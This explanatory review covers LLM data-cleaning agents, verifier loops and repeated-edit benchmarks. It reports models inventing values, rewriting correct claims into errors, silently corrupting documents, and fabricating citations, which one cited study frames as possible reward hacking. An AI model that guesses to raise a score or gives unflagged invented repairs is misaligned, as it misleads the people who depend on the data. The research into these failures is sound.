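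The planted errors also suited A1. In every copy, 25 of them were missing values, wrong data types, out-of-range numbers or duplicate rows, which are the problems A1 checks for. Fadlallah acknowledges that planted errors may be more regular and visible than natural ones. A1 would probably do worse on errors that depend on meaning, such as a diagnosis that doesn't fit the patient's treatment.

The profile helped the model most, since ten sample rows can contain only a few of a table's errors. Executable checks raised F1 by another 0.095, and the three later additions each changed it by less than 0.05.

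### Right cells, wrong values

Fadlallah calls a repair "safe" if it addresses a planted error that should be repaired. An "unsafe" repair addresses a value that the program should have preserved, flagged or sent to a person, and an "unnecessary" one matches nothing planted. These labels depend only on which problem the program tried to repair. A separate score, the repair match, is the share of planted-error repairs that contained the correct value.

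Every repair falls into one of the three groups, so the rates add up to 1 in any run with at least one repair. Runs without repairs seem to count as zero. The sum of a version's average rates therefore gives the share of its nine runs that contained any repairs:

| Version | Safe | Unsafe | Unnecessary | Runs with repairs | Repair match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 0 | 0 | 0.222 | 2 of 9 | 0 |
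| A1 | 0.770 | 0.064 | 0.167 | 9 of 9 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 0 | 0.111 | 1 of 9 | 0 |
| A3 | 0.444 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 9 | 0.028 |
| A4 | 0.556 | 0 | 0 | 5 of 9 | 0 |
| A5 | 0.222 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 9 | 0 |
| A6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 9 | 0 |

A1 had a safe-repair rate of 77% but never proposed the correct value. Only A3 had a repair match above zero, and one correct repair out of four in a single run would be enough to produce its score (0.25 / 9 ≈ 0.028).

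Some of these repairs may have been impossible. The rest of the row rarely determines a missing loan amount, so the error is underdetermined, like "M. Weber" in the seed table. Flagging the cell would have been better than filling it.

### What A6's zeros show

A6 made no unsafe or unnecessary changes, but this can't be attributed to its conservative policy. As Fadlallah points out, both rates were already zero in A5, which lacked the policy. A5 also seems to have attempted repairs in only two runs, so the policy had little to prevent. A program that made no changes would also score zero on both rates.

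The five unusual but valid values in each copy should have tested caution more directly, but A3 to A6 probably never listed them as problems, or listed them without deciding what to do. All four agents scored zero for preserving these values, but the score covers only the valid values that an agent listed as problems, and it is also zero if there were none. Repairing even one of these values would have raised an agent's unsafe rate above zero. The experiment therefore can't show how these agents would treat a real radiation spike. A1 listed some of the valid values and left all of those unchanged.

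The safety scores may understate the benefit of the policy because they do not count wrong values written in place of planted errors. A5 aimed its repairs at planted errors, but none of the repairs contained the expected value. A6 avoided writing such wrong values by making no repairs.

A6 could still give a person a useful list of suspicious values, since 88.5% of its entries matched planted errors. But it listed 12.8 problems per run and made only 3.4 decisions, so many of the problems probably had no recommended action. On the original tables, it averaged 139 seconds per run, compared with 0.08 seconds for A1, which gave a longer but less precise list.

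A cautious agent can still correct data. ARMS, the agent that corrected the HuBMAP records, also erred mostly by leaving fields blank, but it reproduced 85% of the reference values. Whether A6's complete abstention is sensible depends on how much harm a wrong repair does compared with an error left in place.

### Rules that cite a source

The agents also wrote rules for the data, such as a permitted range for a column. Fadlallah counts a rule as unsupported if it cites none of the available evidence. On the damaged copies, A5 and A6 had the lowest rate of unsupported rules, 3.7%. On the original tables, the rates were 66.7% for A0, 11.1% for A5, 3.7% for A6 and 2.8% for A4, which had no source ranking. The advantage of ranking therefore did not hold consistently on the original tables, and the differences among A4, A5 and A6 are small enough that they could be due to variation between runs.

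A rule can also cite a source that has little to do with it. Fadlallah measured citation alignment by scoring the word overlap between each decision and its evidence, with the same kind of score as the title test for bibliography entries. The average was 0.036 for A5 and 0.041 for A6, or about one shared word in 25. The measure is crude, because a general policy on sensor spikes can apply to a decision about one reading without sharing many words with it, but such low scores still give little reason to trust the citations. Adding source ranking and then the conservative policy reduced the share of decisions that cited any evidence, from 78% in A4 to 63% in A5 and 52% in A6.

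Even an official source can be wrong. The financial table is German Credit, a widely used set of loan records, and the evidence for it included metadata from its documentation. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's page for *South German Credit* (2019), the original release has "severe errors in the coding information". In one example from *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the documentation reverses the code for foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appear to be German. An agent that relied on this documentation could misread the table and still write a rule that counts as supported.

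The ranking formula would have done little to prevent this. It gave the most weight, 30%, to a source's authority, and 15% to its consistency with other evidence. But every source received a consistency score of 0.7, so contradictions between sources could not affect the ranking.

The evidence collection had only 17 records, and some were cleaning policies rather than facts about the data. An agent with access to the internet or a company's own files might find better evidence, or more misleading evidence. Fadlallah is the study's only author, and no independent expert reviewed the decisions on the original tables. The study used one small model, three repeats and no significance tests, so the ranking of the agents could easily change in another study. The failure to repair is a more secure finding because it was nearly total. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), a survey of the field,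 also describes cleaning agents as lacking effective safeguards against "hallucinated cleaning" and accumulating errors.

### When the model knows where the errors are

Fadlallah's agents missed most of the errors, so poor detection could partly explain their poor repairs. Zhang and colleagues separated repair from detection by giving models the exact locations of the errors.

The researchers used 154 table-question pairs from *RADAR* (2025), a benchmark that plants errors in real tables. A typical question asks for the average return on a film's budget. Four paid students, working in pairs, reviewed the tables for errors that could affect each answer, and one of the researchers settled disagreements. The reviewers edited a row if the table determined every correction it needed, and otherwise dropped it. For example, a trip's missing duration can be calculated from its start and end times,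 but if the end time is missing too, they would drop the row.

Three models then answered the questions using the original table, a version with the errors marked, and a version with the reviewers' repairs. The prompt for the marked version included the rule the reviewers followed, which was to correct a value if the table supports a reliable replacement and otherwise exclude the row. The results table shows the share of correct answers.

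| | Original | Errors marked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus, reading only | 16.2% | 18.8% | 29.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, reading only | 35.7% | 31.8% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, reading only | 18.8% | 22.7% | 37.0% |
| Qwen Plus, running code | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, running code | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini, running code | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% |

With code and a repaired table, the models answered nearly every question correctly, so the questions and the arithmetic were not the main obstacle. Marking the errors closed only 13% to 22% of the gap between the original and repaired tables, and even these gains were statistically uncertain. Most of the difficulty was in deciding what to do with a value known to be wrong. The marks may have made the task slightly harder, because they added text to the cells, which a program had to remove before calculating.

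Zhang and colleagues then built a workflow to help with both steps. A model inspects five copies of the table, each with the rows in a different order, because its chance of noticing an error depends on where the row appears. When GPT-5 Mini read a table directly, it found all the relevant rows in 44% of cases when they were near the top and 61% when they were near the bottom. The workflow combines the five lists of suspected errors and gives the model detailed guidance on when to edit, drop or leave a row.

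Across all 313 questions in this part of the benchmark, the workflow raised accuracy by 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points over the same models running code without it, but final scores were only 50% to 68%. Of the 141 reviewed Qwen Plus cases with relevant rows, the combined list included every such row in 111, but the model answered 39 of those 111 incorrectly. The list also included at least one suspect row in 10 of the 13 cases where no error affected the answer. Automatically repairing everything on the list would therefore have damaged sound data.

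### Physical laws as a substitute for a clean copy

The reviewers could edit a row when its other values determined the missing one. In some sciences, physical laws provide many more relationships of this kind. Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) use them in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* to check measurements that GPT-4o extracted from papers about crystals. The measurements describe how a voltage changes the way a crystal bends light, and no curated database of them exists. A crystal's symmetry requires some of these values to be zero, so a program can reject any nonzero number in those positions without knowing what the paper reported.

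In the latest run, the checks stopped 402 of 816 extracted values, sending 215 to a person and rejecting 187, each with a recorded reason. The researchers could compare 112 of the accepted values, from three papers, with a hand-made reference, and found that 30 were defective. Further checks that needed no reference, mainly symmetry rules, caught 21 of the 30.

Manoj and colleagues also tested equations that link several properties of the same crystal. They introduced ten realistic errors into measurements of two materials, changing one value at a time. The equations exposed eight of the errors and pointed to the wrong value.

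Leaving errors in place can also do harm. In a test dataset with known errors, 89% of the twenty largest values were wrong before cleaning, and a search for the best material starts with the largest values. An agent that flags errors without repairing them would help only if the people running the search excluded the flagged values. For German Credit, even flagging errors accurately would be harder, because no physical law connects a borrower's age with the size of a loan.

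## Second checks and repeated edits that damage sound values

A common safeguard against hallucinated corrections is to have a second model check the output and rewrite whatever it finds wrong. This removes many errors, but the checker sometimes rejects correct values, and its rewrites can then damage them. In a test on medical answers, fewer than half of the claims that the checker rejected were actually wrong. Corrections had introduced 17 of the 49 errors counted in the final answers.

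Most of the evidence comes from text rather than tables. It covers the damage that correction does in general and does not isolate the effect of a missing specification.

### Checking answers against cardiology guidelines

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, used 160 questions based on four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology. The guidelines are full of exact thresholds for diagnosis and treatment. The test worked as a loop:

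1. GPT-5.4 answered a question from memory in six or seven sentences.
2. GPT-4.1-mini split the answer into claims, each stating one fact.
3. A program found the five guideline passages closest in meaning to each claim.
4. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as the verifier, used the passages to label the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable.
5. GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted claims, and the new answer went back to step 2, up to three times.

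The researchers tried four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each three times, for 1,920 runs in all. The loop converged in 85.2% to 95.1% of cases, depending on the search method. Convergence means only that the verifier no longer refuted anything. GPT-5.4 might have fixed the error or made the claim too vague to refute, or the verifier might have missed an error.

The researchers reviewed all 606 claims that the verifier refuted on the first pass. Baghirli, a physician, confirmed the ones they classed as real errors.

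| What the review found | Refuted claims |
|---|---|
| Real error | 284 |
| Consistent with the guideline | 235 |
| Correct according to another source, and not contradicted by the guideline | 50 |
| Follows a different version of the guideline | 37 |

Only 47% of the claims the verifier refuted were real errors, although it rarely rejected a correct claim. It accepted 14,274 claims, nearly all of them correct, and wrongly refuted 235, less than 2% of the correct claims. False alarms made up more than half of the refutations because real errors were rare, as they are in most tables. If a table has 100 errors in 10,000 cells, a checker that finds all of them and wrongly flags 2% of the correct cells will produce 198 false alarms.

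### Correct claims rewritten into errors

Many of the 606 refuted claims were repeats of the same claim in different runs. After grouping the repeats, Masimov and colleagues traced what happened to each distinct claim:

| Outcome | 59 real errors | 75 correct claims wrongly refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Rewritten into an error, or into a different error | 4 | 15 |
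| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted after the last rewrite | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |

The loop corrected 38 errors and turned 15 correct claims into errors, or about one new error for every 2.5 it fixed. The ratio was similar for bibliography entries when a model searched and revised in one step.

GPT-5.4 is a stronger model than GPT-4.1-mini, but it kept the original wording for only 12 of the 75 wrongly refuted claims. Its prompt listed the verifier's objections and included an instruction to fix them. Masimov and colleagues conclude that the verifier's reliability limits the system more than the quality of the rewriting does.

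The verifier still refuted 76 claims in the final answers. Of these, 27 were correct and 49 were errors. Corrections had introduced 17 of the errors, and another 26 were original errors that the loop had not fixed.

The 49 errors appeared in 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%. This figure greatly understates how many answers contained an error, because it leaves out every error that the verifier accepted. Baghirli reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five wrong. One put a heart-rate threshold at 175 beats per minute instead of 170. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. That would be about 450 errors, or one for every four answers.

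### Edits to answers that annotators had marked as clean

It can be hard to tell whether an edit did any damage. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) uses answers that models wrote from retrieved documents. They come from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people have marked the passages that the documents don't support.

A detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers. The annotators had marked unsupported passages in 740 of these and none in the other 176. A second model then checked each claim in the flagged answers against the source document. The researchers compared three ways of handling the claims it rejected: deleting them, replacing them with text from the source, and having a model rewrite them.

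The pipeline edited 83.5% of the 176 clean answers that the detector had flagged, or about 147. It left alone the 1,581 clean answers that the detector had not flagged, so it edited about 8% of all the clean answers. The 176 flagged answers kept 74.6% of their text on average when the pipeline deleted rejected claims, and 90.0% when it rewrote those claims instead.

The annotations suggest that many of these edits were unnecessary. Of the rejected claims that the researchers could match to the annotated text, only 40% overlapped a passage that people had marked as unsupported. But three models acting as judges, including the one that had checked the claims, found unsupported content in 74% to 98% of the clean answers before any repair. The annotators may have missed some errors, in which case some of the edits were useful. The judges may also have been too strict, and one of them labelled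 more than 94% of answers as faulty both before and after repair. No person compared the quality of the edited answers with that of the originals, so Mulakkayala and colleagues conclude that they can't tell useful edits from harmful ones with their data.

At least one edit, which the paper prints as an example, was plainly harmful. The pipeline replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with "Additionally, the menu is too scattered and overwhelming." The new sentence passed the final check for source support because it came from the source. The check did not test whether the replacement was about the same thing as the original claim.

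### Twenty edits to the same document

Damage can also build up without a checker, when a model edits the same file repeatedly. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark covering 52 kinds of document, including ledgers, crystallography files and recipes. Of the 19 models they tested, the best three lost an average of about 25% of a document's content over 20 edits.

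The benchmark uses pairs of instructions that should cancel out, so it needs no reference copies of the edited documents. In one pair, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into a separate file for each type of expense, then merges the files back in date order in a new session. A perfect model would restore the original ledger. Ten of these round trips make 20 edits.

For each kind of document, the researchers wrote a program that extracts the content so that the result can be compared with the original. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply. The table gives the average scores of the best three models. The last column shows how many runs lost at least 10 points in a single round trip.

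| | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a sudden loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |

Sudden losses account for more than 80% of the damage, so a file can stay almost intact through several edits and then lose a large part of its content in the next. Counting entries before and after would miss most of the damage from the best models. Missing entries account for only 22% to 27% of the loss for the two Claude models, compared with 70% to 73% for the two weakest models. The rest comes from entries that are still there but have changed.

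Repeated edits also damaged files made of structured records. Laban and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on five files that consist of lists of entries, including a ledger and a spreadsheet, each cut to several lengths. After 20 edits, the average score was 91.4% for files of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% for files of about 10,000. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, structured records such as ledgers averaged 91.5%, below science and engineering files (97.3%) and code and configuration files (95.6%). Python code was the main exception to the general decline. After 20 edits, 17 of the 19 models kept at least 98% of the content.

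The method measures whether content survives, not whether the edit in between was correct, and it can't show which half of a round trip caused an error. In about one step in six, the model carried out only part of the instruction, which probably made the edit easier to undo and the score too high. GPT-5.4 kept 87% of the content when it repeated one pair of instructions ten times, compared with 67% when the pairs varied, so someone who makes the same routine correction every week may see less damage than the main results suggest.

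In May 2026, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* described the benchmark as a stress test with little human oversight. It added that deployed products can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. The original paper tested only basic tools for reading and writing files and running code, and these lowered GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5% to 68.3%.

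Newer models probably do better, since scores rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, which was released 16 months later. But *DocOps* (2026), a later benchmark of document editing by agents, reports that performance falls substantially when tasks are longer and the agent has to preserve a file's structure.

### What a check needs in order to help

A check is most useful when it brings evidence that the first model lacked. The cardiology loop could correct errors because the verifier had guideline passages that GPT-5.4 had not seen when it wrote the answer. A second check against the same passages adds less. When Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 recheck the 606 refuted claims, it refuted 234 of the 284 real errors, but also 113 of the 235 claims that were consistent with the guideline. If the loop had rewritten only the claims that both models refuted, 61% of them would have been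 real errors, up from 47%, but the loop would have left 50 real errors uncorrected.

Disagreement between models is still a good guide to what a person should review. The second model disputed 11 of the accepted claims in Baghirli's sample, and 3 of those 11 claims were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89.

A check also needs to compare the new value with the original, preferably by program. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how closely two documents matched in meaning. When the documents were similar in length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in scores from specialised programs. After a model splits a ledger, a short program could instead confirm that every transaction appears once with its date and amount unchanged.

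This comparison is easier when the model changes little. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) tested how models fix computer code. An explicit instruction to preserve the original halved the unnecessary changes by one version of Grok 4.3 without reducing its success rate. With the same instruction, DeepSeek R1 also made fewer unnecessary changes, but its success rate fell from 82% to 78%.

A program can also limit each edit and test it before keeping it. *PatchWrite* (2026) presents a system that changes one line of a manuscript at a time and keeps the change only if it passes a set of checks. At first, a quarter of the jobs produced no usable edit because the prompt did not explain how to delete a line. Adding that instruction solved the problem, but only 84.9% of the edits that passed the checks fully fixed the fault.

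Finally, people need a way to undo bad edits. Asking the model to reverse its own work is risky, since even the best model in DELEGATE-52 lost about 3% of the content in the first round trip. Restoring a saved copy recovers all the original data but discards any good repairs made since. A log of each cell's old value, new value and supporting evidence lets a person reverse one repair and keep the rest, much as the reversible scripts in Fadlallah's agents were meant to do. In the seed table, a logged change from "Austr." to "AT" with no supporting source would be an obvious one to review.

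*RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter system for documents that several people or programs edit at once. Before an edit, a model lists the files that may change, the maximum number of changed lines and the passages that must remain. A program then previews the result and either saves exactly that version or rolls it back. If someone else has changed the file since the edit began, the program does not save the edit. The researchers planted a fault in each of 144 test runs, and the system saved none of these faults while completing 136 of the requested edits.

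In some of these runs, a second model reviewed the list of limits before the edit. The review made the limits fit the task better in 7 of 48 cases and worse in none, but the system completed 46 of 48 edits both with and without it. In a larger test, the system completed 151 of 180 edits with the review and 161 without it. Neither version saved any planted faults, whereas a method that applied edits without these limits saved 132 of them. The tests covered small edits to documents in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and did not check whether the new text was true.

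## Why models fill the gap, and when a repair is worth writing

Edit limits and saved copies reduce the damage from a wrong value, but it is better not to write one. Language models often do so anyway, partly because of how developers train them and partly because of what users ask for. The usual repair scores encourage this. When a program's F1 is 0.56, one more repair raises the expected score if it has more than a 28% chance of being right. But if a silent error harms the people who depend on the data ten times as much as a flagged blank, they should want a chance above 90%.

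### Facts without a pattern

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation of why models guess. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. A model can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns. But a person's birthday doesn't follow from anything else about them, so the model can know it only if it has seen it. When it hasn't, the likely continuation of "She was born on" is still a date, so the model writes one.

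Kalai and colleagues turn this into a proof. A model gives every plausible statement a probability, so anyone can use it as a classifier by calling a statement valid when its probability is above a certain threshold. They show that:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements / false statements) − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own statements that are false. The misclassification rate is the share of statements it misclassifies in an even mix of valid statements and random false ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text at the threshold, and pretraining tends to keep it small. For birthdays the middle term is small too, because each person has 364 wrong dates, so a model that can't tell right birthdays from wrong ones must produce wrong ones.

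For facts with no pattern, a model's error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many others the text leaves out.

Identifiers, such as M. Weber's register number, are facts of this kind, and models recall them better when they appear often in print. The theory fits bibliographies less well. In a follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that references are a prominent source of hallucinations, even though most publications are mentioned many times and models should therefore rarely get them wrong. They suggest that a neural network stores such details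 less reliably than a database does.

The proof doesn't mean that a finished product must make errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites another proof, that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and write "I don't know" to any other. It would make no errors, but it would be of little use for cleaning an unfamiliar table.

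### Requests that call for a value

The wording of a request can greatly affect how often a model makes something up. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked 12 versions of openly available models 900 questions about legal, scientific and medical publications. A third of the questions were about works that do not exist. Some versions were base models, which have had only pretraining, and the rest had also been trained to follow instructions.

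An estimated 34% of the instruction-trained models' answers contained a fabricated citation when the prompt had no added instruction. This rose to 74% when the prompt asked for at least two citations. It was 45% when the prompt asked for an equally long answer without mentioning citations, so length explains only part of the increase. Across all 12 versions, permitting uncertainty in the prompt reduced the share of answers with any citation from 68% to 32%.

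Naboulsi asked whether models fabricate citations because training rewards answers that look well sourced, and concluded "possibly, but not proven". Ordinary instruction-following could produce the same results. Most of the rise in fabrication had also appeared by the end of the first stage after pretraining, when models learn to imitate example answers. The stages that use preferences or rewards come later. Three base models fabricated less when asked for citations, but they rarely cited anything. A fourth, added later, increased its fabrication rate from 48% to 72% when asked, so the effect doesn't always depend on training after pretraining.

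A cleaning prompt is a similar request, often with no way for the model to flag a cell. Models invented slightly more SNOMED CT codes when they had to code every phrase on a list. But none of the researchers compared a required field with an optional one while keeping everything else the same, so the effect on data cleaning is an inference.

### Tests that score a blank as a failure

Later training could teach a model to leave gaps, but Kalai and colleagues argue that this is discouraged by the tests that developers care about. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than a blank. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the other gave partial credit.

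Their 2026 paper shows the effect on 4,326 short factual questions. Each of four models answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the model gave its first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows the scores without and with this check.

| | Accuracy | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
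| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

Subtracting the second score from the first gives the share of wrong answers. With the check, GPT-5's share fell from 44% to 14%, but its accuracy also fell by 7 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

This shows what the scores reward, but not that they made the models guess, because nobody trained two otherwise identical models on different scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) puts part of the blame on human raters, who often prefer confident answers during training, but this is also mainly an argument about incentives.

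There is better evidence that models fail to use information they have. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten small models just before they wrote the first word of a reply. They compared each model's strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin a phrase such as "don't know". The difference distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions much better than chance, but the tendency to answer was still stronger in 27% of the unanswerable cases.

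Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small part of each network, where earlier components make an answer more likely and later ones make it less likely, but often too weakly. A simple classifier using these components' activity chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did on their own. Models could therefore abstain better without learning new facts. The study doesn't show which part of their training caused the imbalance.

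### A missing rule may not cause any doubt

These explanations work for the seed bank's register numbers, but less well for "Germany". A model that writes "Germany" has good reason to be confident about the country, and nothing in the row shows that the column needs a code. A reward for abstaining when unsure would not help, because the model has no reason to be unsure.

Kalai and colleagues exclude from their theory errors that nobody can recognise from the question and answer alone. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning land lines, and the model answers about mobile phones. In data cleaning, the solution is to supply the specification or have the model ask for it.

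The evidence for the different causes varies in strength:

| Possible cause | Evidence | Tested on data cleaning? |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the rules or permitted values | Results improved when researchers supplied them | Yes, on the HuBMAP records among others |
| The value follows no pattern | A proof for simplified facts, and better recall of identifiers that appear often in print | Partly, through correlations |
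| The prompt asks for a value | More fabricated citations when the prompt asks for them | No |
| The output has no place for a blank | Slightly more invented codes when every phrase needed one | Not on its own |
| Tests give no credit for a blank | A proof about scores, and the comparison on factual questions | No, and the effect on training is inferred |

### How F1 rewards guessing

Repair scores penalise wrong edits, unlike plain accuracy, but the penalty is mild. With R correct repairs, P edits and E errors, the F1 defined for the seed table simplifies to:

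F1 = 2R / (P + E)

Suppose a program considers one more edit, which has probability p of being a correct repair. The edit adds 1 to P and, on average, p to R:

expected F1 = 2(R + p) / (P + E + 1)

This is higher than the old score if:

(R + p)(P + E) > R(P + E + 1)

p(P + E) > R

p > R / (P + E) = F1 / 2

At an F1 of 0.56, any repair with more than a 28% chance of being right is worth attempting. This threshold is half the F1, and F1 can't exceed 1, so the threshold can't exceed 50%.

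The threshold is lowest for the programs that make the most mistakes. DeepSeek's F1 was 0.16 on the hospital columns with syllable names, so its threshold was 0.08. A random guess at the missing digit of a phone number is right about one time in ten, so inventing phone numbers gave a slightly higher expected F1 than leaving them alone. The threshold for precision is stricter, because p must be higher than the current precision. Expected recall rises whenever p is above zero.

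### The data owner's threshold

The owner of a table cares about the consequences of each value. Say that a correct value costs nothing, a silent error costs w, and a flagged blank costs b. Writing a value with probability p of being right has an expected cost of (1 − p)w, so it is better than a blank when:

(1 − p)w < b

p > 1 − b/w

If a silent error is 10 times as harmful as a blank, a repair is worth writing only if it is at least 90% likely to be correct. If the error is only twice as harmful, the threshold is 50%, and if the two are equally harmful, the data's owner should accept any guess.

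The choice between "AT" and "AU" for "Austr." shows the conflict. If both are equally likely, p is 0.5 for either repair. This is above the bar of 0.11 set by the seed table's F1 of 0.22, so guessing is better for the score. The owner with a bar of 0.9 would rather have a flagged blank.

HuBMAP's ontology fields give a rough illustration, if precision stands in for p. With w = 10 and b = 1, the baseline's 36.5% precision gives an expected loss of about 6.4 per written value, compared with 1 for a blank. ARMS, with 91.9% precision, has an expected loss of about 0.8. On average, the baseline's values were therefore worse than blanks, and those of ARMS were slightly better. This result depends on the assumed values of w and b. Writing a value is better than leaving a blank only if w/b, the harm of a silent error relative to that of a blank, is below 1/(1 − p). That limit is about 12 for ARMS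 and 1.6 for the baseline.

The calculation leaves out a good deal:

- Precision is an average. The baseline probably wrote some values that were almost certain and others that were hopeless, and the rule should apply to each cell separately.
- The average depends on how it counts repeated values. ARMS's deduplicated precision was 87.8% before the researchers excluded fields with invalid references, which gives a cost of 1.2 and reverses the verdict.
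- Wrong values differ in cost. "Nanogram" in place of "ng" does far less harm than a wrong barcode size.
- Blanks become more expensive as they accumulate, because people have limited time to fill them. An unflagged blank may also go unnoticed.
- Errors can be linked. A single wrong rule applied to 1,000 rows may do more harm than 1,000 unrelated mistakes.

The rule can also justify an agent that makes no repairs, provided that none of its proposed values would have reached the bar.

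Kalai and colleagues use the same threshold in a different form. They score a right answer 1, a blank 0 and a wrong answer −L, so answering has a higher expected score than leaving a blank when p is above L/(1 + L). The owner's costs of 10 and 1 correspond to a penalty of 9. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the four models in their test abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, which is worse than if they had never answered.

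A cleaning benchmark could adopt such a penalty, whether or not the prompt states it. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that answer questions from retrieved documents. It applies a penalty of 4, which implies a confidence threshold of 0.8 for answering, but leaves the rule out of the prompt. This measures the behavior customers get by default, while stating the rule tests whether a model can adapt to how much errors matter to the data's owner.

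### Whether a model's confidence can supply p

The owner's rule needs a value of p for each repair, and the obvious source is the model's own confidence. This works if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the values it gives with 90% confidence are right. Models are often well calibrated after pretraining, according to Kalai and colleagues, but later training can change this. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Choosing among terms returned by a search is a similar task, but writing a value freely is not, because there are many possible answers and many ways to write each one.

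LasRepair++, a data repair system by Chen and colleagues, shows how a cleaning program can use confidence. GPT-5 looks at the column names and some sample rows once to decide which columns help to repair which others. A much smaller model, T5-large, then writes the repairs. The program puts them into the table, trains the small model on the result and repeats the process up to ten times.

Wrong repairs could spread from round to round, so the program estimates how reliable each one is:

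1. It takes the small model's leading candidates for the first token of the repair and converts their scores into probabilities.
2. For each column, it averages the probabilities given to a particular token and uses the average as that token's threshold.
3. It gives a repair a confidence of zero if no candidate reaches its threshold.
4. It averages the confidences in each row, and rows with low averages count for less in the next round of training.

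The average F1 over seven datasets was 0.81 with this weighting and 0.73 without it, so confidence is useful for deciding what to learn from. But the published algorithm doesn't use it to decide which repairs to write, and fills every cell the detector has flagged, even when the confidence is zero. That suits a score like F1, where at 0.81 a repair is worth writing if its chance of being right is above about 0.41, but not an owner who needs that chance to be 0.9.

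The confidence would also be a poor substitute for p in some columns. Every IMDb film number starts with "tt", so a model can give the opening a high probability even when it can't predict the digits. The thresholds are also relative. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.3 wherever it appears in a column, the threshold is 0.3 and every use passes. Chen and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, each round increases the probability the model gives to its own repairs, but this doesn't necessarily make the repairs more accurate. F1 rose over the rounds, from 0.67 to 0.87 on four datasets, but they didn't test whether confidence matched accuracy.

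Other researchers train models to state their confidence honestly. *CalibraRL* (2026) uses this reward for an answer:

reward = 2y − 1 − λ(c − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, c is the stated confidence, and λ is the weight of the penalty. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is λ[p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²], which is lowest when c = p. Overstating or understating confidence therefore lowers the model's expected reward. A separate reward for abstaining depends on a reliability threshold. The paper compared thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on three sets of questions, and none was best in every setting.

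*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows how to build a chosen threshold into such a reward. The method subtracts from each answer's reward what an answer at the threshold confidence would have earned, using one value for right answers and another for wrong ones. The expected reward for answering is then zero at the threshold, and below it abstaining has the higher expected reward. In principle, a developer could set the threshold to an owner's requirement of 0.9. Both papers study question answering, so their methods still need testing on table repairs.

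For now, an owner can estimate p by checking a random sample of repairs from each column or type of error, without relying on the model's confidence. If the true success rate were only 90%, the chance of no errors in 29 repairs would be 0.9^29, or just under 5%. So if all 29 are correct, that is reasonable evidence that p is above 0.9 for that group. Checking also catches errors the model is confident about, such as "Germany", if the person checking has the specification.

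### What a schema can guarantee

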